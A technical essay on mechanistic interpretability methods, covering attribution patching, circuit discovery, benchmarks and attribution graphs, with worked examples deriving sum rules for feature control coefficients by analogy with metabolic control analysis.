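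Zhang and Wang instead compute the network-wide term, which takes one more backward pass. A version that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task at that scale. They also compute a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, to identify which components need correcting.

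All of this improves estimates of the effect of changing one component. Patching two components together adds a cross term, δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j, which is a small-change version of the interaction term from the two-feature example. The number of such terms grows with the square of the number of components, and Zhang and Wang leave them out. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses a few real patching runs to learn the estimate's systematic errors, but it states that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from them will be faithful.

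### From scores to circuits

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests connections one at a time. It represents the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another's input. Working backwards from the model's output, ACDC replaces the signal on each edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

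ACDC keeps earlier deletions in force while it tests later edges. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, it therefore deletes the one it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. The circuit it finds depends partly on the order of testing.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaced these tests with edge attribution patching (EAP). An edge's score is the change in the sending component's output times the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to the receiving component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are again enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores. Because EAP scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, it can score two interchangeable edges near zero and miss both.

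These two methods now serve mainly as baselines, and EAP-IG is a common choice in applied work. For instance, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied EAP-IG to four open models of up to about 4 billion parameters, adding edges until the circuit recovered at least 85 percent of the behaviour. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers rank edges by attribution and then confirm the important ones by intervention.

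Sparse feature circuits, a method associated with Samuel Marks and colleagues, use sparse-autoencoder features as nodes instead of heads and MLPs. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe each feature's weight as its total effect, which is the change in the model's performance if the feature's activation were 0. Each edge's weight is the direct effect of one feature on the next. Early versions of feature circuits removed each active feature in turn, which is slow even for small models. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, and then discarded the features and edges with small effects. In a circuit for subject-verb agreement in the small model Pythia-70M, Jafari and colleagues found that relevance coefficients gave about the same faithfulness as integrated gradients with less computation.

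### Testing a circuit

The most common test of a circuit is faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The usual formula is

f = (m(C) - m(∅)) / (m(M) - m(∅))

where m is the behaviour score, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model -2 and the circuit 2.5, then f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same score as the full model, and a higher value means that it has overshot.

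A faithful circuit can still leave out important parts. In the earlier example, where either of two features is enough, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0 while the full model still scores 4. Completeness is a test for such omissions. In their 2023 study of the indirect-object task, Kevin Wang and colleagues define a circuit as complete if removing any subset of its components affects the circuit and the full model in the same way. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so researchers can check only a sample.

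Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. In the same study, a component meets this criterion if removing it has an effect after some set of other components has been removed. Components A and B can therefore both stay in the circuit, even though removing either one alone has no effect.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Papers used to define faithfulness in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with four language models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's edges upwards, and the benchmark plots faithfulness against size. Small circuits that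 work well improve a method's score, so the benchmark doesn't need a separate minimality test.

The benchmark's circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. Its circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The table gives some of the CMD values. "Counterfactual" means that signals outside the circuit take their values from another prompt during discovery, and "mean" means that they take an average value.

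| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
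| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best on average, and scoring edges worked much better than scoring whole components. Activation patching of each edge, which measures the effects that EAP only estimates, was best on GPT-2 but poor on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor result could be because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once.

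Another test used a small model trained to contain a known circuit. The best method ranked a true edge above a false one about 81 percent of the time, while activation patching did so only 28 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Later methods have improved the scores, especially CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. A combination of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect objects, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team did well on distance, partly by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Distance on the GPT-2 task had little room for improvement, and the best entries reached 0.02.

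*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) then reached an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry on the leaderboard. The method learns an importance score for each component. At each training step, it picks a random circuit size, mostly keeps the highest-scoring components, and shifts the others towards their values on another prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Learning the scores together avoids the main weakness of scoring components separately.

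A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A CPR of 5.6 therefore means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, perhaps because they leave out components that work against it. It does not mean that they explain the model 5.6 times as well. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large circuits, and they propose an additional measure based on how often small circuits still favour the right answer. On this measure, their method was better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others.

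### Sensitivity to the ablation and the prompts

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the signals outside the circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size, measuring faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Among circuits found by four discovery methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

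Some of these reversals happen for reasons other than ablation, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer when two options are nearly tied. To isolate the effect of ablation, Geng and colleagues made controlled changes to known circuits and varied only the replacement signals. On a task where the model completes a year with a later one, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4 percent of pairs when the signals came from other prompts, 6.2 percent when they were averages, and 53.4 percent when they were zeros.

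The check on new prompts itself used signals from other prompts, so the comparison favours that kind of ablation, but a change from 4.4 to 53.4 percent is still too large to ignore. Geng and colleagues think the components left in the circuit behave differently because they receive unusual inputs. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong preferences, which supports this explanation, although the team had selected those cases for the test.

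The choice of prompts matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find a GPT-2 circuit for indirect-object sentences with two people. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences and -0.62 on sentences with three people. Because the circuit barely worked on its own task, this is weak evidence about how well good circuits generalise, but it shows that faithfulness on one task may be a poor predictor of faithfulness on a slightly different task.

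### How an attribution graph is built

The Dallas circuit came from an attribution graph, which describes the model's computation on a single prompt in more detail than the methods above. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start by replacing the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the largest transcoder preserved the most likely next token on only half of a set of test prompts.

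For the prompt under study, they therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) emphasises that the resulting model has the same activations and outputs as the original only for that prompt.

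The graph has nodes for the input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is a virtual weight. This weight adds up all the linear routes from what s writes to what t reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The total input to a target feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

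h_t = sum of A_(s→t) over all sources s

Suppose a Texas feature gets 2.0 from a Dallas feature, 0.6 from a feature for the word "state" and -0.1 from an error node. These three edges account for its entire input of 2.5.

Each edge is an activation times a gradient, so the calculation resembles attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value. Unlike in attribution patching, the gradient stops at other features, which leaves only the direct effect. One backward pass from a target gives its edges from all earlier nodes, and the software repeats this for each target. Hanna and colleagues built a public version that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

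The shares add up exactly to a feature's input but not to its activation, because the activation stays at zero until the input passes a threshold. If the threshold for the Texas feature were 1, removing the Dallas edge would lower the input to 0.5 and switch the feature off, even though the edge supplied only 80 percent of the input. Tracing effects along longer paths requires further assumptions, and researchers have to check the results by intervening on the original model.

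### What the graph leaves out

The most serious omission from attribution graphs is why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" promoting "Sally" as the output, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the earlier letter B, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

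Error nodes can also hide the computation. On a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were errors, so the graph didn't show what had led the model to refuse. By default, the graph leaves out inactive features too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, known names suppress "can't answer" features, and this suppression may be what allows the model to answer. Finding such features usually requires a second prompt on which they are active.

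Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's score for a pair of tokens is, before the softmax, a product of the two tokens' vectors:

score = x_queryᵀ W x_key

Writing each vector as a sum of features turns the score into a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature, plus terms for biases and errors. Each pair's term becomes zero if either of its features is removed, so giving each feature full credit would count the term twice.

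In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the effect of the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" on those heads' attention scores, the model predicted other typical aunt names instead.

Another prompt was a question about whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and another group did so when it was wrong. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original type of graph would have included edges from the banana features without showing which heads carried them or why.

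To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders between layers instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand. Their method explains attention scores more directly than attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across tokens, so a token may receive attention because the others scored low, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

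The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University keeps the transcoders and adds a separate set of features for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used these features to trace how a two-layer model repeats an earlier sequence, but found little else of interest in a model that small. The approach now works on the larger Qwen3-1.7B, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users generate the graphs online. Each attention feature comes with a list of the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends.

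## Control coefficients for features and what they add up to

A control coefficient for a feature requires a quantity analogous to an enzyme's amount. A natural choice is a gain, a multiplier on the feature's activation that normally equals 1. The coefficient is then the percentage change in the behaviour score per one percent change in the gain. This definition, the worked examples and the sum rules below are original, though several extend published results about gradients.

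### From gains to attribution patching

Suppose the model computes a feature's activation in the usual way, then multiplies it by a gain g_i before passing it on. The feature's control coefficient on the behaviour score M is

C_i = (g_i / M) × ∂M/∂g_i, with g_i = 1

All later features are free to respond to the change, just as a metabolic pathway is free to settle after a change in one enzyme.

Changing the gain by one percent changes the activation a_i by one percent, so the chain rule gives

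C_i = a_i × (∂M/∂a_i) / M

The control coefficient is the loss that attribution patching predicts from zero ablation, divided by the score. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and it can miss effects in the same cases as attribution patching, such as when attention is saturated.

The match holds only for zero ablation. If the replacement values came from a second prompt, as with Dallas and Oakland, a feature for the word "capital" could have the same activation on both prompts, which would make its estimate zero. Its control coefficient could still be large, because the model's answer depends on the question being about a capital.

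Researchers have used gains before, mostly on attention heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) gave each head a mask variable, set to 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is removed. They showed that the derivative with respect to this variable equals the head's output times the gradient, and used its average absolute value to decide which heads to delete. They could delete about 20 percent of the heads in a translation model and 40 percent in BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. Ranking heads by this measure gave better results than ranking them by the damage from removing each one separately.

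Taking absolute values stops positive and negative effects on different examples from cancelling, but it also means that no sum rule holds. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) also keeps the sign of the derivative, which separates the heads that promote an output from those that suppress it.

Dividing by the score turns the derivative into a percentage, which makes behaviours with different scores easier to compare. The result also doesn't depend on the units of a feature's activation. Doubling a transcoder feature's activations and halving its output weights would leave its control coefficient the same.

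### Two features with a total of 1.5

A small circuit shows what happens to the total. The input has the value 1. Feature A doubles it, so A = 2. Feature B adds A to the input, so B = 2 + 1 = 3. The behaviour score is A + 2B = 8. With a gain on each feature, the score becomes

M = 2g_A + 2g_B × (2g_A + 1)

At the normal gains of 1, the derivative with respect to g_A is 2 + 4 = 6, and the derivative with respect to g_B is 2 × 3 = 6. Both control coefficients are 6/8 = 0.75, and they add up to 1.5.

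The extra 0.5 arises because part of A's effect on the score passes through B. That path contributes 4 points of the score, which are counted in full for both features. The gradient estimates are exact for both features. Removing A leaves B with a value of 1 and the score with a value of 2, so the true loss is 6. Removing B also leaves a score of 2.

The total can still be read as the percentage by which the score rises when every gain rises by one percent. If both gains in the circuit are 1.01, the score is 8.1204, an increase of 1.505 percent. The extra 0.005 percentage points above 1.5 come from the interaction between the two changes.

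### Counting the features on each path

The same reasoning works for any number of features, as long as the circuit is locally linear. This means that the set of active features stays the same, the attention patterns and normalisation factors are constant, and each feature's activation is a weighted sum of inputs from earlier features and sources. A source is anything other than a feature that supplies a value, such as a token's starting vector, a bias (a constant that the model adds) or an error node.

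The score is then a sum over all the paths that lead from a source to the score. A path's strength, s_p, is the source's value multiplied by every weight along the path, so it can be negative. Each feature on the path also multiplies the strength by its gain:

M = sum over all paths of s_p × (the gains of the features on path p)

Differentiating with respect to one gain keeps only the paths that contain that feature. Its control coefficient is

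C_i = (sum of s_p over the paths through feature i) / M

In other words, it is the share of the score that passes through the feature. Adding up the coefficients of all the features counts each path once for every feature on it. If path p contains n_p features, then

C_1 + ... + C_n = (sum over all paths of s_p × n_p) / M

The total is the average number of features per path, weighted by signed path strength. The two-feature circuit has three paths:

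| Path | Strength | Features on the path | Strength × features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → A → score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input → B → score | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Input → A → B → score | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | | 12 |

Dividing 12 by 8 gives 1.5, as before.

Because the weights can be negative, this average can be lower than the number of features on any path. Suppose that one path has one feature and a strength of 10, and a separate path has three features and a strength of -2. The score is 8 and the coefficients total (10 - 6)/8 = 0.5. A low total can therefore mean that long paths oppose the behaviour, rather than that the circuit is simple.

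*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) proves a related rule for the weights of a network with no biases or skip connections. If one multiplies each weight in a layer by the output's gradient with respect to that weight, the products add up to the output. The sum over all layers is therefore the output times the number of layers. No averaging is necessary because every path in such a network has the same length.

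### When the total is 1

The path rule guarantees that control coefficients add up to 1 only for a set of features that every path crosses exactly once. In a layered network without shortcuts or biases, each hidden layer is such a set. The two-feature circuit has no such set, because feature A alone misses the path that goes straight from the input to B, feature B alone misses the path that goes straight from A to the score, and including both features counts the path through A and B twice.

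In a transformer, features in the same layer do not feed into each other, so their coefficients don't double-count anything. Nanda similarly notes in *Attribution Patching* that the attributions of attention heads add up within a layer but not across layers. However, the residual stream carries information past each layer. If the coefficients of the features in one layer total 0.4, the remaining 0.6 of the score bypasses them. The shares add up to 1 only if this remainder is included as a separate item.

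Another option is to put gains on the connections instead of the features. In the example, the two connections that leave the input carry 6 and 2 points of the score, which gives coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. The two that enter the score carry 2 and 6 points, which gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the coefficients in each pair add up to 1.

Tanaka, Kunin and colleagues state a general theorem of this kind in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*. It concerns sets of parameters that separate a network's inputs from its outputs, where every parameter in the set is necessary for the separation. For networks with ReLU or similar units, multiplying each parameter by its gradient and adding up the products gives the same total for every such set.

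That condition is too weak for a network with shortcuts. In the two-feature circuit, separating the input from the score by cutting the connections from the input to A and from B to the score requires both cuts. But the longest path uses both connections, and their coefficients add up to 1.5. The theorem requires the stricter condition that each path crosses the set once.

Tanaka and colleagues used the theorem to explain why pruning, which deletes a network's least important weights, sometimes fails. Since every layer has the same total score, a layer with more weights has a lower average score per weight. Methods that delete the lowest-scoring weights across the whole network can therefore delete an entire large layer and make the network untrainable. Small control coefficients can mislead in a similar way, because a feature may have one just from sharing its layer with hundreds of other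 active features, even if the layer as a whole is essential.

Attribution researchers call this kind of sum rule completeness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires the attributions of all the inputs to add up to the output minus the output for a baseline input, such as a black image. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, in a smooth model, completeness and two other requirements force the attributions to equal gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero if the model is linear. Completeness is a reasonable requirement for inputs, because none of them feeds into another. When features feed into each other, however, it conflicts with giving each feature full credit for its indirect effects.

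### Nonlinear features

Some sum rules hold even without the strong assumption of local linearity. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that gradient times input satisfies completeness in any network whose output doubles whenever its input doubles. A ReLU network without biases has this property, and the team found that removing the biases had surprisingly little effect on accuracy in their image tasks. If the output instead grows as the k-th power of the input, the products sum to k times the output, so they must be divided by k to satisfy completeness.

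Biases matter because they create thresholds. Suppose a feature's activation is 1.1 and the score is the amount above a threshold of 1, so the score is 0.1. The gradient is 1, so the estimated drop in the score from removing the feature is 1.1, although the score can fall by only 0.1. The control coefficient is 11, which correctly predicts that a one percent rise in the feature raises the score by 11 percent but is useless as a measure of the feature's share of the score.

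The opposite problem is saturation, where the control coefficient is zero even if the feature is responsible for the entire score. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance to deal with both problems. It follows the input from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the effects that pass through each hidden unit on the way. The conductances of the units in any one hidden layer add up to the change in the output.

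In an image-recognition network, however, conductance correlated less strongly with the effects of removing single filters (0.79) than gradient times activation did (0.92), on a sample of 100 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test favours the gradient, since removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative. When they used each measure to select five filters and trained a classifier on them, average accuracy was 69 percent with conductance and 57 percent with gradient times activation. So a measure that satisfies a sum rule may be better for some purposes but worse for predicting the effect of a single intervention.

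### Path lengths in attribution graphs

Published attribution graphs give a rough idea of how large the totals could be. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, which each read and write at a single layer. Path length is the number of edges from an input token to an output token. A path has one fewer feature than it has edges, so the averages correspond to about 1.3 and 2.7 features per path.

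These averages come from unsigned graphs, in which Ameisen and colleagues replaced every edge with its absolute value and rescaled the edges into each node to add up to 1. The path rule therefore doesn't apply to them directly. If it did, the control coefficients would total about 1.3 with one kind of transcoder and 2.7 with the other, for the same model.

The two-feature circuit shows why the signs matter. When all its connections are positive, the unsigned calculation gives the correct total of 1.5. Suppose instead that A directly lowers the score, so that the score is -A + 2B = 4. The coefficients become 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, for a total of 2. The unsigned calculation still gives 1.5, because ignoring the signs makes this circuit identical to the original.

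The averages also cover only the paths that start at input tokens. By the same unsigned measure, these paths account for about 61 percent of the influence on the output with the cross-layer transcoder, but only 37 percent with the per-layer ones. The rest of the influence starts at error nodes. The figures of 1.3 and 2.7 are therefore weak evidence about the true totals, though they suggest that the type of transcoder could make a large difference.

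One reason for the difference is repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. In the per-layer graph, every Copenhagen feature would get full credit for the path's effect, so the total would rise even though the features all represent the same idea.

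### The effect of normalisation

So far, we have treated the normalisation factor as constant. In the real model it depends on everything in the residual stream, and letting it vary changes the total completely.

For example, a final state of (3, 4) is the sum of the components (3, 0) and (0, 4). The model divides the state by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). Reading this vector along the direction (1, 0) gives a score of 0.6.

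With frozen normalisation, the length stays at 5 when a component changes. The first component then contributes 3/5 = 0.6 and the second contributes nothing. With live normalisation, the length changes too. If the gains are g_1 and g_2, the score is

M = 3g_1 / √(9g_1² + 16g_2²)

The derivatives at gains of 1 are 0.384 and -0.384. The second component adds nothing in the direction of the score, but it makes the state longer, which reduces the first component's share.

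| | Component (3, 0) | Component (0, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with frozen normalisation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Contribution with live normalisation | 0.384 | -0.384 | 0 |
| Actual loss from removal | 0.6 | -0.4 | 0.2 |

Dividing by the score of 0.6 gives the two components control coefficients of 1 and 0 with frozen normalisation, and 0.64 and -0.64 with live normalisation. The live values are correct for small changes. When a component is removed completely, the frozen value happens to be exact for the first component, but the live value is much closer for the second.

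The live total is zero because normalisation discards the length of the state. If both components double, the state doubles and so does its length, so the score stays the same. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved the general result for the form of normalisation called LayerNorm. Passing gradient times input back through this step leaves only a fraction

ε / (ε + variance)

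of the total, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and the variance is that of the vector's entries. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the fraction is 0.001 percent. Ali and colleagues restore the total by treating the scale as a constant, which is the same as freezing it.

The control coefficients also sum to zero across a whole transformer. Suppose we multiply everything written to the residual stream by the same gain h, including the tokens' starting vectors, the attention outputs, the features, the biases and the error terms. The vector entering the first layer is then h times as long, but the layer normalises it and computes its usual output. The gain multiplies that output by h, so the stream is still exactly h times its normal value. The same happens at every later layer, and the final normalisation removes the factor h before the model computes its logits.

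Any score based on the logits stays the same, so the live control coefficients of all these contributions add up to 0. This rule holds as long as ε is negligible and every part of the model reads the normalised stream, even if attention is not frozen and the features are not linear. The features' own coefficients add up to the negative of the total for everything else, which need not be 0.

In practice, the difference between frozen and live normalisation is large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small. They compared the true effect of subtracting a head's output from the final state with an estimate that kept the normalisation frozen. The estimate's average error was 49 percent of the average true effect. By the same measure, the frozen estimates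 in the two-component example are off by 40 percent.

The team then fine-tuned a version of the model in which constants replaced the varying scales. The error in the direct effects fell to zero, as it must when no scale is left to vary. However, attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of its error comes from other nonlinear parts of the model.

Frozen normalisation is convenient for building attribution graphs but less suitable for predicting the size of an intervention's effect. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in their frozen model and in the original, the effect sizes diverged badly over several layers, and they suspect the missing normalisation was responsible. Anyone who reports control coefficients should therefore state which kind of normalisation they used.

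### Comparison with the summation theorems

The summation theorems for metabolism follow from what happens when every enzyme increases by the same factor. Applying the same test to features gives several different totals:

| What increases by a factor h | What happens to the output | Total of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| All enzymes, with a steady flux as output | Multiplied by h | 1 |
| All enzymes, with a steady concentration as output | No change | 0 |
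| All components of the final state, normalisation frozen | Multiplied by h | 1 |
| All contributions to the residual stream, normalisation live | No change | 0 |
| Both features in the two-feature circuit | 8 becomes 4h + 4h² | 1.5 |
| A chain of k features with no other paths | Multiplied by h to the power k | k |

With live normalisation, the control coefficients for a behaviour score add up to 0, as they do for a concentration, so any positive coefficient requires a negative one elsewhere. Like Westerhoff's totals for metabolism, this total provides no information about a particular case, because the architecture fixes it in advance.

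The closest match to the flux theorem applies only to the last step of the model, where the components add up to the final state. When earlier features are included, the sum of the coefficients depends on the paths. In the two-feature circuit, it also depends on the gains. When both gains are 2, the score is 24 and the coefficients total 1.67 instead of 1.5.

The difference between features and enzymes is clearest in a chain. In an unbranched pathway of ten enzymes, the flux control coefficients add up to 1, so they average 0.1. In a chain of ten linear features, each coefficient is 1 and the total is 10. Increasing one enzyme by 1% lowers the concentration of the substance it consumes, which limits the gain in flux, whereas increasing a late feature by 1% has no effect on the earlier features that activate it.

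Hofmeyr derives this restraint from the steady-state condition, which he differentiates to find how the concentrations shift. The flux control coefficients combine the direct effect of a change with the effect of those shifts. A transformer computes its logits in a single forward pass and has no steady-state condition to satisfy, so there is no reason for its features' coefficients to add up to 1.

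### Problems with dividing by the score

Many behaviour scores lack the natural zero that a flux has when no material moves through the pathway. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the control coefficients for any single logit. If the two-feature circuit's score were a logit, adding 8 to every logit would raise the score from 8 to 16. This would lower each coefficient from 0.75 to 0.375 and their total from 1.5 to 0.75.

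Using the difference between two logits removes this problem because the constant cancels, but biases that favour one answer remain. In Nanda's example from GPT-2 Small, a bias raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", while the average difference between the right and wrong names is about 3. If the rest of the model favours the right name by 3, the difference is 4 when the answer is "John" and 2 when it is "Mary". A feature that contributes 1 on both prompts would have a coefficient of 0.25 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second. Averaging the difference over prompts with the names swapped cancels the bias.

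Dividing by the score distorts the coefficients more when the score is near zero. A feature that contributes 0.5 to a score of 0.1 has a coefficient of 5, and a small change in the prompt could move the score to -0.1 and the coefficient to -5. When the score is negative, features that raise it have negative coefficients, so the signs are easy to misread. It is safer to report the undivided contributions alongside the score. Hofmeyr also derives his main results with unscaled coefficients and normalises them only afterwards.

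For a set of prompts, averaging the contributions and the scores separately before dividing is usually better than averaging the coefficients. Suppose a feature contributes 1 point to a score of 4 on one prompt and 0.5 to a score of 0.1 on another. The average of the two coefficients is 2.6, almost entirely because of the second prompt. Dividing the average contribution by the average score gives 0.37.

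Error nodes and biases can change the total even when the features stay the same. If an error node added 2 points directly to the two-feature circuit's score, the score would be 10 and each coefficient would be 0.6. The total would fall to 1.2 because the new path contains no features. A lower total in a real graph could therefore mean that the circuit has shorter paths or that the transcoder has missed more of the computation.

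Inactive features always have a coefficient of zero, since zero multiplied by any gain is zero. This includes features whose absence matters, such as the suppressed "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To measure their influence, a researcher would have to add activity to them instead of multiplying it, but a change from zero can't be expressed as a percentage.

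## From direct effects to total effects

Counting paths by hand is manageable for two features, but an attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Each edge gives a direct effect, whereas a control coefficient measures a total effect. Metabolic control analysis and circuit tracing both calculate total effects from direct ones by inverting a matrix. In a metabolic pathway, the inversion must also account for effects that can travel in loops.

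### Control coefficients from elasticities

The metabolic calculation starts from two matrices. The stoichiometric matrix N records how much of each substance each reaction makes (positive entries) or uses up (negative entries). The elasticity matrix ε records how strongly each reaction responds to each substance. If no group of substances has a fixed total, Hofmeyr's solution is

C_S = -(N ε)^-1 N

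C_J = I + ε C_S

C_S contains the control coefficients for concentrations, and C_J contains those for fluxes. To get percentages, one first multiplies each column of N by the steady rate of its reaction. The identity matrix I represents the direct effect of extra enzyme on its own reaction, and ε C_S adds the effect of the resulting concentration changes.

In the earlier pathway of two enzymes and one intermediate, N is (1, -1) and the elasticities are -0.5 and 1. N ε is therefore -0.5 - 1 = -1.5, and the concentration coefficients are 2/3 and -2/3. Enzyme 1's control of the flux is 1 - 0.5 × 2/3 = 2/3, and enzyme 2's is 0 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. These match the values from the summation and connectivity theorems.

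Hofmeyr also combines the two theorems into a single matrix, E, whose inverse contains all the independent control coefficients. For this pathway, E has the rows (1, 0.5) and (1, -1). The first column contains ones because both reactions carry the same flux, and the second contains the elasticities with their signs reversed. The inverse has the rows (2/3, 1/3) for the flux and (2/3, -2/3) for the concentration. An experimenter who has measured the control coefficients can also invert their matrix to find the elasticities.

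The figure of 1.5 comes from feedback. In *Putting the "Control" in Metabolic Control Analysis*, Rao, Sauro and Arkin redraw pathways as signal-flow diagrams from control engineering, where simple reactions appear as local feedback loops. In the two-enzyme pathway, each reaction's response to the intermediate is one such loop, and their strengths of 0.5 and 1 add to 1.5.

Rao and colleagues analyze such diagrams with Mason's rule, which gives the total effect of one point on another as a sum over the paths between them, corrected for loops. Without loops, the total effect is just the sum over paths. A single forward pass through a transformer has no loops, so the sum over paths used for features is a special case of the method used for metabolism.

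### The influence matrix

Ameisen and colleagues sum the paths in an attribution graph with what they call the indirect influence matrix. It uses the unsigned, rescaled edges behind their average path lengths. Their formula is B = (I - A)^-1 - I, where A is the matrix of rescaled edges. Since A and B already name the features in the two-feature circuit, it is clearer to call the edge matrix W and the influence matrix T:

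T = W + W² + W³ + ... = (I - W)^-1 - I

W contains the single edges, W² the paths of two edges, W³ the paths of three, and so on. If the graph has no loops, the series stops at the longest path, so the inverse always exists.

In the two-feature circuit, feature A gets its whole value of 2 from the input. Feature B gets 1 from the input and 2 from A. The score gets 2 from A and 6 from B. W is therefore:

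| Target | Share from the input | Share from A | Share from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

B's influence on the score is 0.75, from its single edge. A's influence is 1/4 from its direct edge plus 2/3 × 3/4 from the path through B, which also totals 0.75. Both values match the control coefficients.

They match because every contribution is positive and the circuit is linear. If A supplies two-thirds of B's value, a one percent increase in A raises B by two-thirds of a percent. The rescaled edge is a local sensitivity, like an elasticity, and multiplying the edges along a path gives the percentage change at the end of the path.

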